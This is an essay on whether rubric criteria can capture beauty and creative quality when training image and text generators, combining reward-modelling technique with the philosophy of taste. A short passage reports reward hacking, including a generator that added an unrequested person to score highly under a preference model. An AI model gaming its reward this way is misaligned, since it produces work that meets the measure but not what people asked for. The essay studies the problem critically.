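# Can aesthetic and creative quality be specified by explicit criteria for model training?

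## How a judgment of quality becomes a training reward

An image generator is a model that produces a picture from a written request, called the prompt. A text generator produces prose or verse in the same way. Developers build both in two broad stages. They first train the model to imitate a very large stock of existing work, good and bad alike. Then they adjust it so that people like what it makes, which requires a measure of quality that is practical to apply to many thousands of outputs. More and more developers get this measure from a rubric, a written list of criteria, often weighted, that another model (the judge model) applies to each piece of work. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) finds criteria of this kind in the technical reports of several large language models. The criteria for one of them, GLM-5, include expressiveness,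 creativity and instruction following.

A list of criteria can include "shows three apples", but whether it can also capture what makes a picture beautiful or a story good is an old question in aesthetics. The question now matters in practice because a generator trained on the wrong criteria will produce a lot of work that meets them but that people don't like.

### Training on a score

The adjusting stage commonly uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, receives a number (the reward) for each, and shifts towards the attempts with higher rewards. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to a common type of image generator. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of images, which differ because the process is partly random. A program or a judge model scores every image. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by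 the spread of the scores, and then slightly changes the generator's internal settings to make images like the above-average ones more likely and images like the below-average ones less likely. The cycle repeats with new prompts. The generator learns only from its own images, so it improves by producing more often the better results it already sometimes produces by chance.

*CANDOR* (2026), a paper on training generators without human labels, points out that a reward matters only through how it compares images made for the same prompt. If a judge gives every image in a group nine out of ten, the generator learns nothing from those scores, even if every image deserves a nine. A harsh judge and a generous one have the same effect on training if their scores differ by the same amounts from image to image.

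Developers usually subtract a further term from the reward, the KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler, who devised the measure behind it), which grows as the generator's outputs drift away from those of the model it started from. The quantity that training maximises is then

average reward − β × (drift from the starting model),

where the developer picks β. A larger β holds the model closer to its start and a smaller one gives it more freedom to chase reward, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods. The penalty does real work. When Liu and colleagues left it out while training on a model of human preference, their measures of image quality held up, but the variety of the images collapsed.

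Some rewards require no judgment of quality. To train an image generator to produce the right number of objects, Liu and colleagues used an object detector to count them and set the reward at one minus the relative error. An image with two lemons receives a reward of 0.67 if the prompt specified three. With this and similar rules for colour and position, they raised the score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an openly available generator, from 63% to 95% on GenEval, a test made up of such prompts. Object detectors can't measure how good a picture is, so a reward for quality has to come from people in some way. Developers have two main methods of obtaining it.

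### Scores learned from people's choices

One way is to show a person two images made for the same prompt and ask which is better. The two images and the recorded answer form a preference pair. From many thousands of pairs, developers train a scalar reward model, which gives each image a single number r and states no criteria. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

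P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If two images have equal scores, the formula gives 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, it gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities the same, and a single score does not show whether an image is good or bad.

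Bradley-Terry assumes that each image has one underlying strength and that differences in taste are noise around it. If half of all viewers firmly prefer a sparse still life and the other half prefer a crowded one, the best-fitting scores for the two images are equal, just as they would be if nobody could tell them apart.

People choose without having to give a reason, and the model learns a pattern from their choices. Lambert presents learning from human feedback as a response to problems that are hard to specify, and mentions "the often inexpressible nature of an individual's preferences". The drawback is that nobody can tell from the resulting number what it rewards. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, an overview for practitioners, describes this as a loss of control, because a set of pairs expresses preferences only in aggregate and a developer who wants to give one quality more weight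 has nowhere to specify that.

### Scores computed from written criteria

A rubric supplies that place. The judge model scores the work on each item, and the rubric reward is in the simplest case a weighted sum:

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K,

where s is the score on an item and w its weight. Systems differ in the details. Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RubricRL*, average ten yes-or-no items written for each prompt, while Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRM*, use graded scores and weights that change with the prompt and add up to one.

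Take a prompt that asks for a still life of three lemons lit from the left, and two images made for it.

| Item | Weight | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three lemons visible | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Light from the left | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| No deformed objects | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| The composition is balanced | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.86** | **0.78** |

Image A wins because its 0.2 advantage on light exceeds B's 0.12 advantage on balance. Training on this pair alone would make images like A somewhat more likely. The lemons carry twice the weight of any other item but don't affect the result, because both images have them. Moving weight from the lemons to balance would make B win once balance weighed more than a third, even though neither picture had changed. Whoever sets the weights decides how much balance a picture can lose in return for light from the correct side, and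 it is far from obvious that this question has a right answer.

Adding up the item scores brings its own assumptions, which Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) set out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, a paper on training language models. Very different sets of item scores can produce the same total. A perfectly balanced still life earns 0.8 if it is lit from the wrong side, and also if it is lit correctly but contains a melted jug. Each item also contributes the same amount whatever the other items show, so light from the left adds 0.2 to any picture, regardless of what it falls on. Developers can avoid the sum by giving the judge model the whole list and asking for one overall mark, as Wolfe describes. But nobody can then fully check how the model reached that mark, which was also the complaint against scalar reward models.

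Anyone can check the lemons, the light and the jug, but judging whether "the composition is balanced" seems to need taste. The philosopher Frank Sibley built an account of aesthetic language on this difference. The scores don't show it, because the 0.3 and the 0.9 appear in the table in the same form as the lemon count. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026), for example, scores every item by the probability that the judge model answers "yes". Shan and Shao observe that written criteria typically define what to evaluate but leave open how. That hardly matters for counting lemons, but for balance the rubric supplies only the word, and the judge model applies a standard it picked up somewhere in its own training. It is therefore unclear how much the written criterion has specified.

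### Four kinds of quality

The still-life rubric mixes several things that people call quality. The items on the lemons and the light measure prompt-following, or how far the image shows what the prompt asked for. The item on the melted jug measures technical soundness. *AtelierEval* (2026), a test of how well people and models write prompts, treats freedom from such flaws as independent of stylistic or aesthetic preference and scores composition separately. The item on balance measures aesthetic appeal, or how good the image looks. In the *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), which describes an image generator, human raters judged this by qualities such as composition, lighting and colour harmony. *Trade-offs in Image Generation* (2025) gives originality its own heading beside aesthetics. The still-life rubric has no item for originality, so an original picture and a routine imitation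 of a Dutch master could both score 1.

A model can outperform a rival on one of these qualities and do worse on another. In LongCat-Image's evaluation, human raters judged it equal to Qwen-Image at following prompts, better on realism and slightly worse on aesthetics. The importance of each quality also depends on the prompt. Kan and colleagues note that physical plausibility matters most for a realistic prompt, while a creative one calls for novelty.

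The two images in a preference pair are made for the same prompt but often differ in style, defects and content at once, so a scalar reward model can predict many choices from the images' looks while detecting little of their content. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang et al., 2026) tested for this by showing reward models a single image and asking them to pick the true description over a false one. On one set of counting questions, three widely used models (ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2) were right 53 to 56% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The newer HPSv3 was right 63% of the time, but the general-purpose model it was built from scored 71%, so training on people's preferences apparently made it worse at counting.

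This matters when comparing rubrics with scalar models, because a rubric can outperform a scalar model by counting lemons correctly. That is a real advantage, but it doesn't show whether the rubric has captured anything about beauty.

### What it would mean to specify quality

In the weakest sense, criteria specify quality if scores computed from them predict which of two images people will choose. For example, if people comparing still lifes usually pick the sharper one, sharpness predicts their choices. But they may not care about sharpness itself, and it may predict their choices only because generators that render sharply also tend to compose well.

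A criterion explains people's choices only if it names a feature they respond to, so that changing that feature alone would change what they pick. A criterion can predict choices without doing this. Kao and colleagues have a model propose written rules from preference pairs, then fit the rules' weights to people's choices with the same logistic function that scalar models use. This process keeps the rules that separate chosen images from rejected ones, which is evidence about people's reasons but does not show that the rules are their reasons.

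A training reward must also remain a good measure of quality when a generator maximises it. A generator rewarded for sharpness will eventually show every pore of a lemon peel, well past the point where anyone enjoys it. Even a correct explanation of why people like a picture can fail in this way, since they may like its strong contrast but dislike the same picture with twice as much. This happens because people chose among one set of images, while training moves the generator towards others that score highly, whether or not they are good. Lambert connects this with Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". He writes that real quality usually rises with the reward for a while, then falls as the reward keeps climbing. Raising the reward without improving quality is called reward hacking. Scalar models are vulnerable to it too. When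 Kao and colleagues trained a generator on HPSv3, it produced a high-scoring picture with a person in it, although the prompt had asked only for a chef's hat behind a snowball.

How far a rubric could succeed in any of these senses depends on how one understands a criterion like balance, and there are three main views. The first is that taste cannot be put into rules, so no list of checkable features can settle whether a picture is balanced or beautiful, and someone has to look at it. The second is that general criteria of quality exist, so balance or unity generally counts in a picture's favour, even when a fault outweighs it. The third is that tastes differ too much for one standard, so a single rubric, like a single scalar score, describes an average viewer whom few actual viewers resemble.

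## The view that taste cannot be put into rules

Particularism is the view that no general principles lead from a work's features to its aesthetic merit. A particularist can still hold that some opinions about a picture are better than others. Mothersill (1984) argues in *Beauty Restored* both that some judgments of taste are true and demonstrable and that there are no principles or laws of taste. On this view, one still life can really be better than another, even though no list of features could have settled which was better before anyone looked.

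### Beauty as something people sense

In early eighteenth-century France, a group of literary theorists called *les géomètres* wanted to make criticism as rigorous as Descartes had made physics. One of them, Jean Terrasson, wrote that nothing prepared a literary critic better than mathematics. Jean-Baptiste Dubos disagreed. In 1719 he pointed out that people judge a ragout by tasting it, without knowing the cook's rules or checking the proportions of the ingredients against geometrical principles of flavour. He thought that people judge poems and pictures in much the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009) calls this idea, that people sense beauty rather than infer it from principles, the "immediacy thesis".

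An obvious objection is that a play is far more complicated than a stew, and following one takes thought. Hume answered by separating understanding a work from judging it. A spectator may have to reason a good deal to see how a plot fits together, but once she understands it, her pleasure in it is not a conclusion she reaches by reasoning.

Kant argues in *The Critique of Judgement* that there can be no principle of taste from which one could deduce that an object is beautiful, because a person has to feel the pleasure directly and cannot be argued into it. If someone reads him a poem he dislikes and cites famous critics to prove that it is beautiful, he will stop his ears and sooner believe that the critics' rules are false, or don't apply to this poem, than let them decide for him. Likewise, if someone lists the ingredients of a dish and he likes every one, he will still taste the dish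 before judging it. He considers even "All tulips are beautiful" a generalisation from judgments of individual tulips, rather than a judgment of taste.

The immediacy thesis describes how people judge, but their judgments may still follow a pattern. Hutcheson and Hume both accepted the thesis, and both thought that taste operates by general principles that observation might discover. A food chemist can predict which stews diners will like, even though the diners judge them without any theory, and a rubric only needs to make predictions of this kind. Kant denied that there are principles of beauty, but not that people can generalise about what pleases. In an earlier note, which Pedersen quotes, he calls the supposed rules of taste merely empirical and makes the judgment of taste the test of whether they are correct. Developers who fit a rubric's weights to people's choices also use people's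 judgments to correct the rules. On Kant's view, however, a picture's score of 0.86 cannot prove that a viewer who dislikes it is wrong.

### What critics do when they give reasons

Critics do argue for their verdicts, or seem to, and this looks like evidence that they rely on principles after all. Arnold Isenberg examined the practice in "Critical Communication" (1949). Suppose a critic praises a painting and points to the wavelike contour that the figures in the foreground form. If this is an argument, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it has to run as follows:

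1. Works of art that have feature p are better for having it.
2. This painting has p.
3. So this painting is better for having p.

To prove that a painting is good by pointing to its wavelike contour, a critic would need the premise that any painting with such a contour is better for it. Isenberg says that nobody accepts a premise like that about any purely descriptive feature before seeing the work, so the critic cannot be proving that the painting is good. He proposes that the critic is instead giving "directions for perceiving". The remark about the contour gets viewers to group the figures in a certain way, and then they see for themselves what the critic saw.

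A developer who wrote a rubric item awarding 0.2 for a wavelike contour would be asserting the principle that Isenberg says nobody believes. The developer would also be in a worse position than a critic, because a critic talks about an existing painting, usually to people who can look at it, while a developer writes the rubric before the generator has made the picture.

The argument has two weak points. First, it claims that nobody accepts such a principle in advance. Frank Sibley called this claim "highly questionable" in a footnote to the paper discussed below. Isenberg put it in terms of liking, and someone who loves the sea may well know beforehand that she will like a picture more if it shows the sea, though that would not make the sea a merit. Second, the argument's first line may be stronger than a critic needs. Stephen Davies and John Bender later proposed weaker principles, which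 hold only within a type of work or only as tendencies.

The Stanford entry argues that even weaker principles most likely come from observation, when someone notices that works already judged good tend to have p. People must then be able to recognise good works without the principle, and the entry concludes that a principle is no sounder than the observations behind it. A critic looking at a painting therefore has little use for one. A developer has more use for one, because nobody has time to look at every picture a generator makes in training, and a generalisation from many people's judgments may also be more consistent than the judgments of one tired rater. But a rubric still depends on the judgments behind it, so if people keep disliking the pictures that score well, the rubric has to change.

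### Sibley on "delicate"

Where Isenberg had asked how a description could support a verdict on a work's merit, Sibley (1959), in *Aesthetic Concepts*, asked how it could support the use of a word like "delicate", which falls somewhere between description and verdict. Kivy (2005), in *Sibley, Frank (1923–1996)*, credits the article with starting the postwar revival of aesthetics in the English-speaking world and describes a deluge of replies.

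Sibley distinguishes remarks that anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence could make from remarks that require taste. The first kind describe non-aesthetic features, such as a painting's pale colours or the kneeling figures in its foreground. The second kind use what he calls aesthetic terms, as when someone says that a painting is serene or lacks balance. His examples of these terms include "unified", "vivid", "delicate", "trite" and "sentimental". By taste he means an ability to notice things, not personal liking.

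He also holds that aesthetic qualities depend on non-aesthetic features. Soft colours and curved outlines may make a picture delicate, and a brightly lit group at its far left may make it unbalanced. When viewers can't say what makes a picture delicate, a good critic can often identify the features responsible. This suggests that a rule connects the features with the word, and Sibley looks for one by comparing "delicate" with words that do have conditions of some kind for their use.

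By definition, a square is a figure with four equal sides and four right angles, so every square is square for the same reason. Nobody is likely to think that "delicate" works like this, since different things are delicate because of quite different features.

"Intelligent" is looser. Being good at chess, mastering facts and following complicated instructions all count towards it, but none is necessary and the list has no fixed end. Each item can count only in favour, so nobody can sensibly call a person unintelligent because she plays chess well, and if she has enough of these abilities, we have to admit that she is intelligent. Sibley says that no description of a vase can compel us in this way to call it delicate. Someone told that the vase is pale pink, somewhat curving and lightly mottled can still doubt, without making a mistake, that it is delicate.

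The concept of a valid contract is loose in another way, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called defeasibility. Offer and acceptance are enough for a contract unless something voids it, such as fraud, duress or lunacy. Nobody can list every voiding condition, but someone who learns that none is present can conclude that there is a contract. By contrast, someone who learns that the vase has no sharp angles, no harsh colours and nothing else that usually spoils delicacy still cannot conclude that it is delicate.

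Sibley accepts that some features are typical of certain aesthetic qualities. It would be odd to call something delicate because of its bright, intense colouring, whereas paleness, slimness, lightness and gentle curves are typical of delicate things. But those features are also typical of things that are washed out, anaemic or insipid. Of two pale, slim, curving vases, one may be delicate and the other insipid, and a description that lists only such features will fit both. A failed picture in the manner of Degas may share more features with a successful one than either shares with a successful Fragonard. Other features are not typical of any particular quality. Regular metre, for example, can make one poem powerful and another monotonous.

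Sibley rejects the idea that the rule exists but is too complicated for ordinary vocabulary. Even if people had a name or a physical sample for every shade and every curve, the shade that makes one picture delicate could still spoil another, because the quality depends on the particular combination, and a slight change to it might be decisive.

Sibley concedes that features can rule an aesthetic term out. For example, a painting that consists only of one or two bars of very pale blue and grey on a pale fawn ground cannot be garish. He also concedes that a rough rule holds for some kinds of object, such as that thinner glass is more delicate, and that a sufficiently horrible description of a face, with one rheumy eye and a warty nose, may leave no doubt that it is ugly. He treats the glass and the face as marginal cases.

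### Zemach's objections and Kulka's reply

Eddy Zemach, who believed that aesthetic value is objective, made one of the most systematic attacks on this thesis. In *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified*, Kulka (2009) sets out and answers his objections but gives up part of Sibley's position.

Zemach's simplest objection is that a word without rules would have no meaning, because nothing would separate correct from incorrect uses. Kulka replies that the negative conditions already rule out some uses as incorrect, such as calling the pale bars garish.

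Zemach also appeals to everyday life. People describe a film to a friend in plain terms, and the friend concludes, often correctly, that it is dramatic or sophisticated or good. Kulka concedes that terms for the kind of work something is, such as "tragic" or "Gothic", do follow from descriptions, as anyone who has heard the plot of *Oedipus the King* can confirm. So do some terms of blame. For example, a play that repeats its first three minutes without change for two hours is boring. Kulka keeps Sibley's thesis only for terms of praise, such as "beautiful" or "well balanced".

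The objection most relevant to image generators comes from Zemach, who points out that a painting could be described completely by a long list of number triads, with two numbers giving each position and one giving the colour there. Such a list is in effect a digital image. If a painting's aesthetic qualities depend on its ordinary features, the list determines whether the painting is delicate. Zemach compares a snob without taste to a colour-blind physicist. The physicist cannot see red but can identify red objects by measuring wavelengths, and the snob could learn to identify delicate objects by their physical features.

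Kulka accepts that a complete description settles the matter, but says it describes only one picture and so gives no rule for judging others. Nor does a nearly complete description give near certainty, as Zemach supposed. Kulka reproduces the *Mona Lisa* with crossed eyes and a twisted mouth, which leaves more than 99% of the number triads unchanged but removes the mystery of the smile. Kulka also answers the comparison with the physicist. Wavelength corresponds to colour in a regular way, while works that share an aesthetic quality need not have anything else in common. For example, a crowded canal scene by Bellini, a portrait by Jawlensky and a still life by Braque are all well balanced, but each achieves this by harmonising elements that belong to it alone.

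The *Mona Lisa* example refutes any measure that treats all parts of a picture alike, but not one that gives the mouth and eyes a great deal of weight, as human viewers do. The argument from uniqueness is weaker. Every smile is also unique, in the shape of the mouth and in the face around it, yet people recognise smiles on faces they have never seen. The differences among balanced paintings show that they share no obvious feature, but there could still be a pattern for a person or a machine to learn.

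### No statable rule and no learnable pattern

Particularists often say that taste cannot be codified, but the claim is hard to interpret. Oddie, writing about value in general, finds codifiability harder to define than the other parts of particularism. For model training, we need to separate at least two meanings. A quality is uncodifiable if nobody can write a usable rule, in non-aesthetic terms, for when it is present. It is unlearnable if no manageable number of examples would teach a learner to recognise it in most new cases.

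Neither of these means that no computable function exists. A digital image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with 256 levels each of red, green and blue, is one of

2^(24 × 1,024 × 1,024) = 2^25,165,824

possible images. That number has more than seven million digits, but it is finite. If the ordinary features of an image fix whether it is delicate, as Sibley says, then a table with one entry for each image would give the right answer every time, and a computer can look things up in a table. So a computable function from pixels to delicacy exists, as a matter of logic. (If the answer also depends on the kind of work people take the image to be, as Kendall Walton argued, the table needs an entry for each kind as well.) Nobody could build such a table, and it would be no help if each entry were unrelated to the rest. What matters for a reward is whether a learner can fill in the missing entries from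 the few that people have supplied.

There is good reason to think a learner can pick up aesthetic words from examples, because children do. They learn "pretty" and "graceful" from a limited number of cases and then apply the words to things their parents never showed them. Philosophers have had a similar argument about moral words. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) discusses the claim that the actions a moral word fits have nothing natural in common, and an objection by Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith that words apply because of how things are. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* argues that when no neutral classification seems to capture everything an evaluative word covers, general factors not specific to evaluation explain why. If that is right, the lack of a neutral definition for "delicate" does not suggest that delicacy can't be learned in the ordinary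 way.

Sibley stresses examples, but he would disagree with part of this. He says people cannot derive from their examples any principles, however complex, that would guide them in new cases. He also thinks learning depends on responses people already have. Children skip or clap to music without instruction and notice roses before grass, and teaching would fail without such tendencies. A model trained on pictures and text has no such responses to build on, so it has to learn their effects from what people have written and chosen.

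Sibley describes a learner in a similar position. A man who lacks taste, and perhaps wants to hide it, studies cases carefully, works out generalisations and uses them to guess which objects are delicate. Sibley grants that he might "frequently say the right things". But he can have no great confidence in his guesses, because a slight change in an object may ruin his calculations without warning. Other people could tell him that a clumsy vase was delicate, and explain why, and he would not detect the deception. Because he guesses that objects are delicate without seeing their delicacy, Sibley concludes that he has not even begun to grasp what delicacy is.

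Training does not depend on the hard question of whether a judge model sees balance or only guesses it. If a man without taste guessed right about nearly every picture a generator made, his scores would work as well as a connoisseur's. The worry about slight changes is more serious, because a generator trained on his scores is likely to hack the reward by finding the cases where his guesses are wrong. Only experiments can show how often this happens.

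Kulka's best-known argument for the restricted thesis also depends on the difference between a rule and a learned ability. He says that if rules governed "exquisitely balanced", someone could publish a manual for masterpieces, and people could produce *Guernica* the way they produce gefilte fish. Since no such manual exists, he concludes that there are no such rules. The lack of a manual is evidence that nobody has been able to write the rules down. But painters who cannot write one still paint balanced pictures. An image generator can produce some too, using a procedure made up of billions of numbers that no reader could follow as instructions.

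In *Aesthetic Appraisal*, Simpson (1975) raises a further doubt by considering what machines could detect. A suitably equipped automaton could recognize that something is red, or that a piece of music is a fugue, because the tests for these properties do not depend on what people say about the object. Simpson argues that the only test for "garish" or "balanced" is human agreement. A model that learned to predict human agreement would not refute him, because it would still have to be checked against people's judgments. His argument implies that such a model would need rechecking over time, because what a group of people agrees to call balanced may change.

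### What a rubric can still contain

If Sibley is right, a list of neutral checks can't guarantee that a picture is good in any respect that takes taste to notice. An image may pass checks for a pale background, soft light and gently curving outlines and still be insipid, and adding more checks of the same sort won't change that. Such checks can still be useful for rejecting pictures. If the prompt asked for a garish poster, a developer can safely fail an image in nothing but pale greys. Kulka thinks that conditions that rule a quality out tell us little about art, because people value art for its successes. They are more useful to someone who has to sort thousands of images, some of them plainly bad.

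Sibley's argument does not count against the item "the composition is balanced", because the item uses an aesthetic term and leaves the judge to apply it. The judge model then has to supply the taste. A developer might try to avoid relying on the model's taste by replacing "balanced" with something measurable, such as a limit on the difference in brightness between the left and right halves. The scores would become more consistent, but on Sibley's account they would no longer measure balance, because a bright group of figures far to the left that unbalances one picture may be what another needs.

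Particularism also fits examples better than definitions. Kant wrote that taste is the faculty most in need of examples because precepts cannot determine it. Scalar reward models learn from examples alone. A rubric could also use them, by showing the judge model some pictures that people found balanced and some that they did not. Sibley's account of how critics persuade suggests other methods. Critics point to a detail, name the quality they want people to see, offer a simile, or ask how the picture would look if a particular yellow were lighter. They also repeat themselves and gesture. A written instruction can do some of this, but it cannot point to details of a picture that does not exist yet.

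Critics do these things to get someone to see a work's qualities. Gorodeisky (2021), in *Must Reasons Be Either Theoretical or Practical?*, quotes Sibley's later claim that an activity which succeeds when someone sees something cannot be called reasoning. She holds that critics do give reasons, but chiefly reasons to appreciate a work and not merely to believe something about it. On either view, a critic has failed if the listener rates a work 0.9 for balance without seeing the balance, whereas a judge model's task is only to produce the rating.

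Isenberg's account also bears on how to combine the items. If a remark about the light is a direction for looking, it is meant to help the viewer take in the whole picture and has no fixed value to add to a total. This suits a judge model that reads the entire list and gives one overall mark better than it suits a weighted sum, although the overall mark is harder to check. A weighted sum needs a judge who can recognise balance, and it also assumes that balance makes a picture better by some regular amount. Sibley kept that question separate from the one in his 1959 paper, and he later defended general criteria of a kind.

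## The view that there are general criteria of quality

Generalists hold that some principles of aesthetic merit apply to many works, even if only as tendencies or within one kind of work. They argue that people's pleasure in pictures and poems has causes, and that someone who studies enough examples should be able to put some of those causes into words. Few of them think anyone can deduce a picture's beauty from a description of it.

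### Principles that observation could discover

Hutcheson, in *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue*, agreed with Dubos that beauty strikes people at once, without any knowledge of principles, just as people taste sweetness without knowing the shapes of the particles that cause it. But he thought the pleasure had a cause, which he called "uniformity amidst variety", and he looked for it first in simple figures. When figures are equally uniform, he thought, the more varied ones are more beautiful, so a square is more beautiful than an equilateral triangle, and a hexagon more than a pentagon. He also thought a square more beautiful than a rhombus, because the two are equally varied but the square is more uniform.

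He said only that these observations would probably hold "for the most part", and he reported cases that don't fit. Adding sides to a figure stops helping once there are too many for the eye to take in. Discords often please in the best music. He wasn't sure why, but suggested that they may refresh the ear or make the harmony that follows more welcome, as shadows set off the bright parts of a picture.

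In *Of the Standard of Taste*, Hume describes the rules of art as general observations about what has pleased people in all countries and ages. Because these rules come from experience, further experience can correct them. His example is the Italian poet Ariosto, who pleases readers despite improbable stories, a jumble of serious and comic styles, and constant interruptions. Hume thinks that Ariosto's clear and forceful expression, his inventiveness and his natural pictures of the passions outweigh these faults. But he adds that if readers enjoyed the interruptions themselves, the interruptions would not be faults, and critics would have to drop the rule against them but not the idea that art has general rules.

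To apply this test, someone has to find out whether a poem pleases because of its interruptions or in spite of them, and they can't tell from its popularity alone. Hume suggests drawing rules from what pleases or displeases when it appears "singly and in a high degree". A developer can try something similar by generating the same picture with and without a cluttered background, although other details often change too. Even if nothing else changed, the comparison would show only how clutter affects that picture, and the later debate is largely about whether such effects carry over to other works.

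### Beardsley's three criteria

The American philosopher Monroe Beardsley, in *Tastes Can Be Disputed*, compares a work of art to a tool. A hammer is good because it can drive nails in skilled hands, and a work of art is good because it can give an aesthetic experience to people who are able to understand it. When critics give reasons, they point to features that are evidence of this capacity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetics*, Beardsley looked for these features through a long historical study of the reasons critics have given.

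Beardsley arrived at three general criteria: unity, complexity, and the intensity of what he called regional qualities. A regional quality belongs to a whole work or a large part of it, not to its separate elements. For example, a landscape can be gloomy even if no single tree in it is. Jovanović (2015) explains in *Consistency, Conversational Implicatures and the Generality of Critical Reasons* that Beardsley thought an increase in any one of the three always makes a work better, provided that neither of the others decreases.

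The proviso deals with works that seem worse for meeting one of the criteria. If a generator adds a lobster, a skull and a dozen glasses to a still life of three lemons and the picture gets worse, the added complexity looks like a fault. Beardsley can reply that the new objects broke up the picture's unity, and that this loss outweighed the gain in complexity. Ariosto's stories show the same trade-off, since they lack coherence but are varied and forceful.

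The criteria do not specify how much unity a given gain in complexity is worth. Any weighted sum of the three scores with positive weights satisfies Beardsley's principle, whether unity makes up a tenth of the total or nine tenths. Without weights, the criteria rank two pictures only when one is at least as good as the other in all three respects. Beardsley imagines two listeners arguing over a quintet by Mozart, which has the subtler texture, and one by Beethoven, which has more vigour. He says that we may safely leave this dispute alone because both works are of such a high order. A developer has to settle such cases, because training compares images that a generator made for the same prompt, and many of these will be about equally good in different ways.

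The proviso also makes the principle hard to test. If people say that a picture lost unity whenever added complexity spoils it, nothing could count against the principle, so a test would have to measure unity independently of how much people like the picture. *Relevance and Generality in Aesthetic Evaluation* (1989), a dissertation on Beardsley, accepts that a work's value lies in its capacity to cause aesthetic experience but denies that only Beardsley's three features contribute to it. Sibley objected that the qualities of a work affect one another unpredictably, so even unity may help one work and harm another.

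### Sibley's general reasons

Sibley nevertheless called himself a generalist. In "General Reasons and Criteria in Aesthetics", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he observes that only some reasons for praise make sense without further explanation. We understand someone who says that a play is good because it is comical, even if we disagree, but we have to ask what she means if she says that it is good because it lasts twelve minutes. Sibley concludes that comicality, grace, balance and dramatic intensity are inherently positive, meaning that they count in favour of a work when nothing else is said about it.

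Qualities that are generally merits, such as humour, can still be faults in a particular work, as when a joke at the wrong moment spoils a tragedy. But a critic who says that humour makes a play worse has to explain what it interfered with, and no such explanation is needed for saying that it makes the play better. With features like yellowness or length, the critic has to explain either judgement.

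This is consistent with the 1959 paper because the two papers are about different steps. The 1959 paper denies that any rules lead from a vase's pale colour and gentle curves to its delicacy. The later paper says that delicacy, once seen, generally counts in the vase's favour. Sibley adds that no mechanical procedure can decide which qualities are actual defects in a given work, and that "one has to judge for oneself". He therefore thinks a critic needs taste at both steps, first to see that a picture is graceful and then to see whether the grace helps it.

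It is unclear how much of a generalist Sibley was. Bergqvist (2010), in *Why Sibley is Not a Generalist After All*, argues that he was a particularist, while Kirwin (2011), in *Why Sibley Is (Probably) Not a Particularist After All*, replies that this is controversial. Jovanović favours a compromise she takes from James Shelley, on which critics' reasons are general but serve to explain a work's value, not to infer it. On that account, a critic can correctly say that one drawing is good because it is graceful without being able to predict that the next graceful drawing will be good. A criterion used as a reward in model training also has to support that prediction.

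Oliver Conolly and Bashshar Haydar defended the stricter position that elegance, grace and similar qualities never count against a work. Strahovnik (2004) sets out and criticises their reasoning in *The Riddle of Aesthetic Principles*. They argue that if grace can become a fault through its interaction with other qualities, then its usual good effect also depends on those qualities and needs just as much explaining. Strahovnik answers that people who call a work elegant have already judged it favourably in that respect, so it isn't surprising that they find no harmful elegance. He also recalls hearing a critic praise Andrzej Stasiuk's novel *Nine* for combining sentimentality with brutality, two qualities that critics usually treat as faults.

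Strahovnik suggests that originality may add value only when a work has some other merit. A weighted sum can't represent this, because a given originality score adds the same amount to the total whether the picture is otherwise good or worthless. A developer could instead multiply the originality score by a score for the picture's other merits, but then originality would no longer have a fixed weight.

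Hume noticed that principles about elegance are easy to accept because everyone who speaks a language praises elegance and blames affectation, since the words themselves express praise and blame. When critics discuss particular works, they turn out to have meant quite different things by these words. Likewise, hardly anyone would object to a rubric item that says "the composition is balanced", but people who agree on the item may still disagree about which pictures satisfy it, so a developer learns very little from their agreement.

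### Principles for one kind of work, and principles that are only tendencies

Stephen Davies and John Bender each weakened the kind of principle that Isenberg attacked, and the Stanford entry compares their versions.

Davies limits each principle to a type of work, such as Italian Renaissance paintings, romantic symphonies or Hollywood Westerns. A wavelike contour might improve every Renaissance altarpiece without improving a Western. A critic can still deduce from such a principle that an altarpiece is better for its contour. The objection is that a single altarpiece spoiled by the contour would refute the principle, and although narrowing the type makes exceptions rarer, nobody has shown that it eliminates them.

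Bender keeps the principle broad but says only that works with the feature tend to be better for it, so one bad work that has the feature doesn't refute it. The objection is that critics don't talk this way. A critic who called a painting "almost certainly good" would sound as if she hadn't seen it. This may be a serious problem for an account of criticism, but it matters little for a rubric. Developers write criteria before the pictures exist, so they can reasonably hope only for well-founded claims about what will probably make the pictures good.

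Kendall Walton's essay "Categories of Art" gives a good reason to think that the kind of work matters. Walton imagines a society without painting, where artists make works called "guernicas". Each has the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica*, but its surface is moulded to stand out from the wall like a relief map, with a different terrain in each one. People who see Picasso's picture as a painting find it violent and dynamic, and hardly notice that it is flat, because all paintings are flat. People who saw it as a guernica would notice mainly its flatness, and might find it cold, lifeless or dull.

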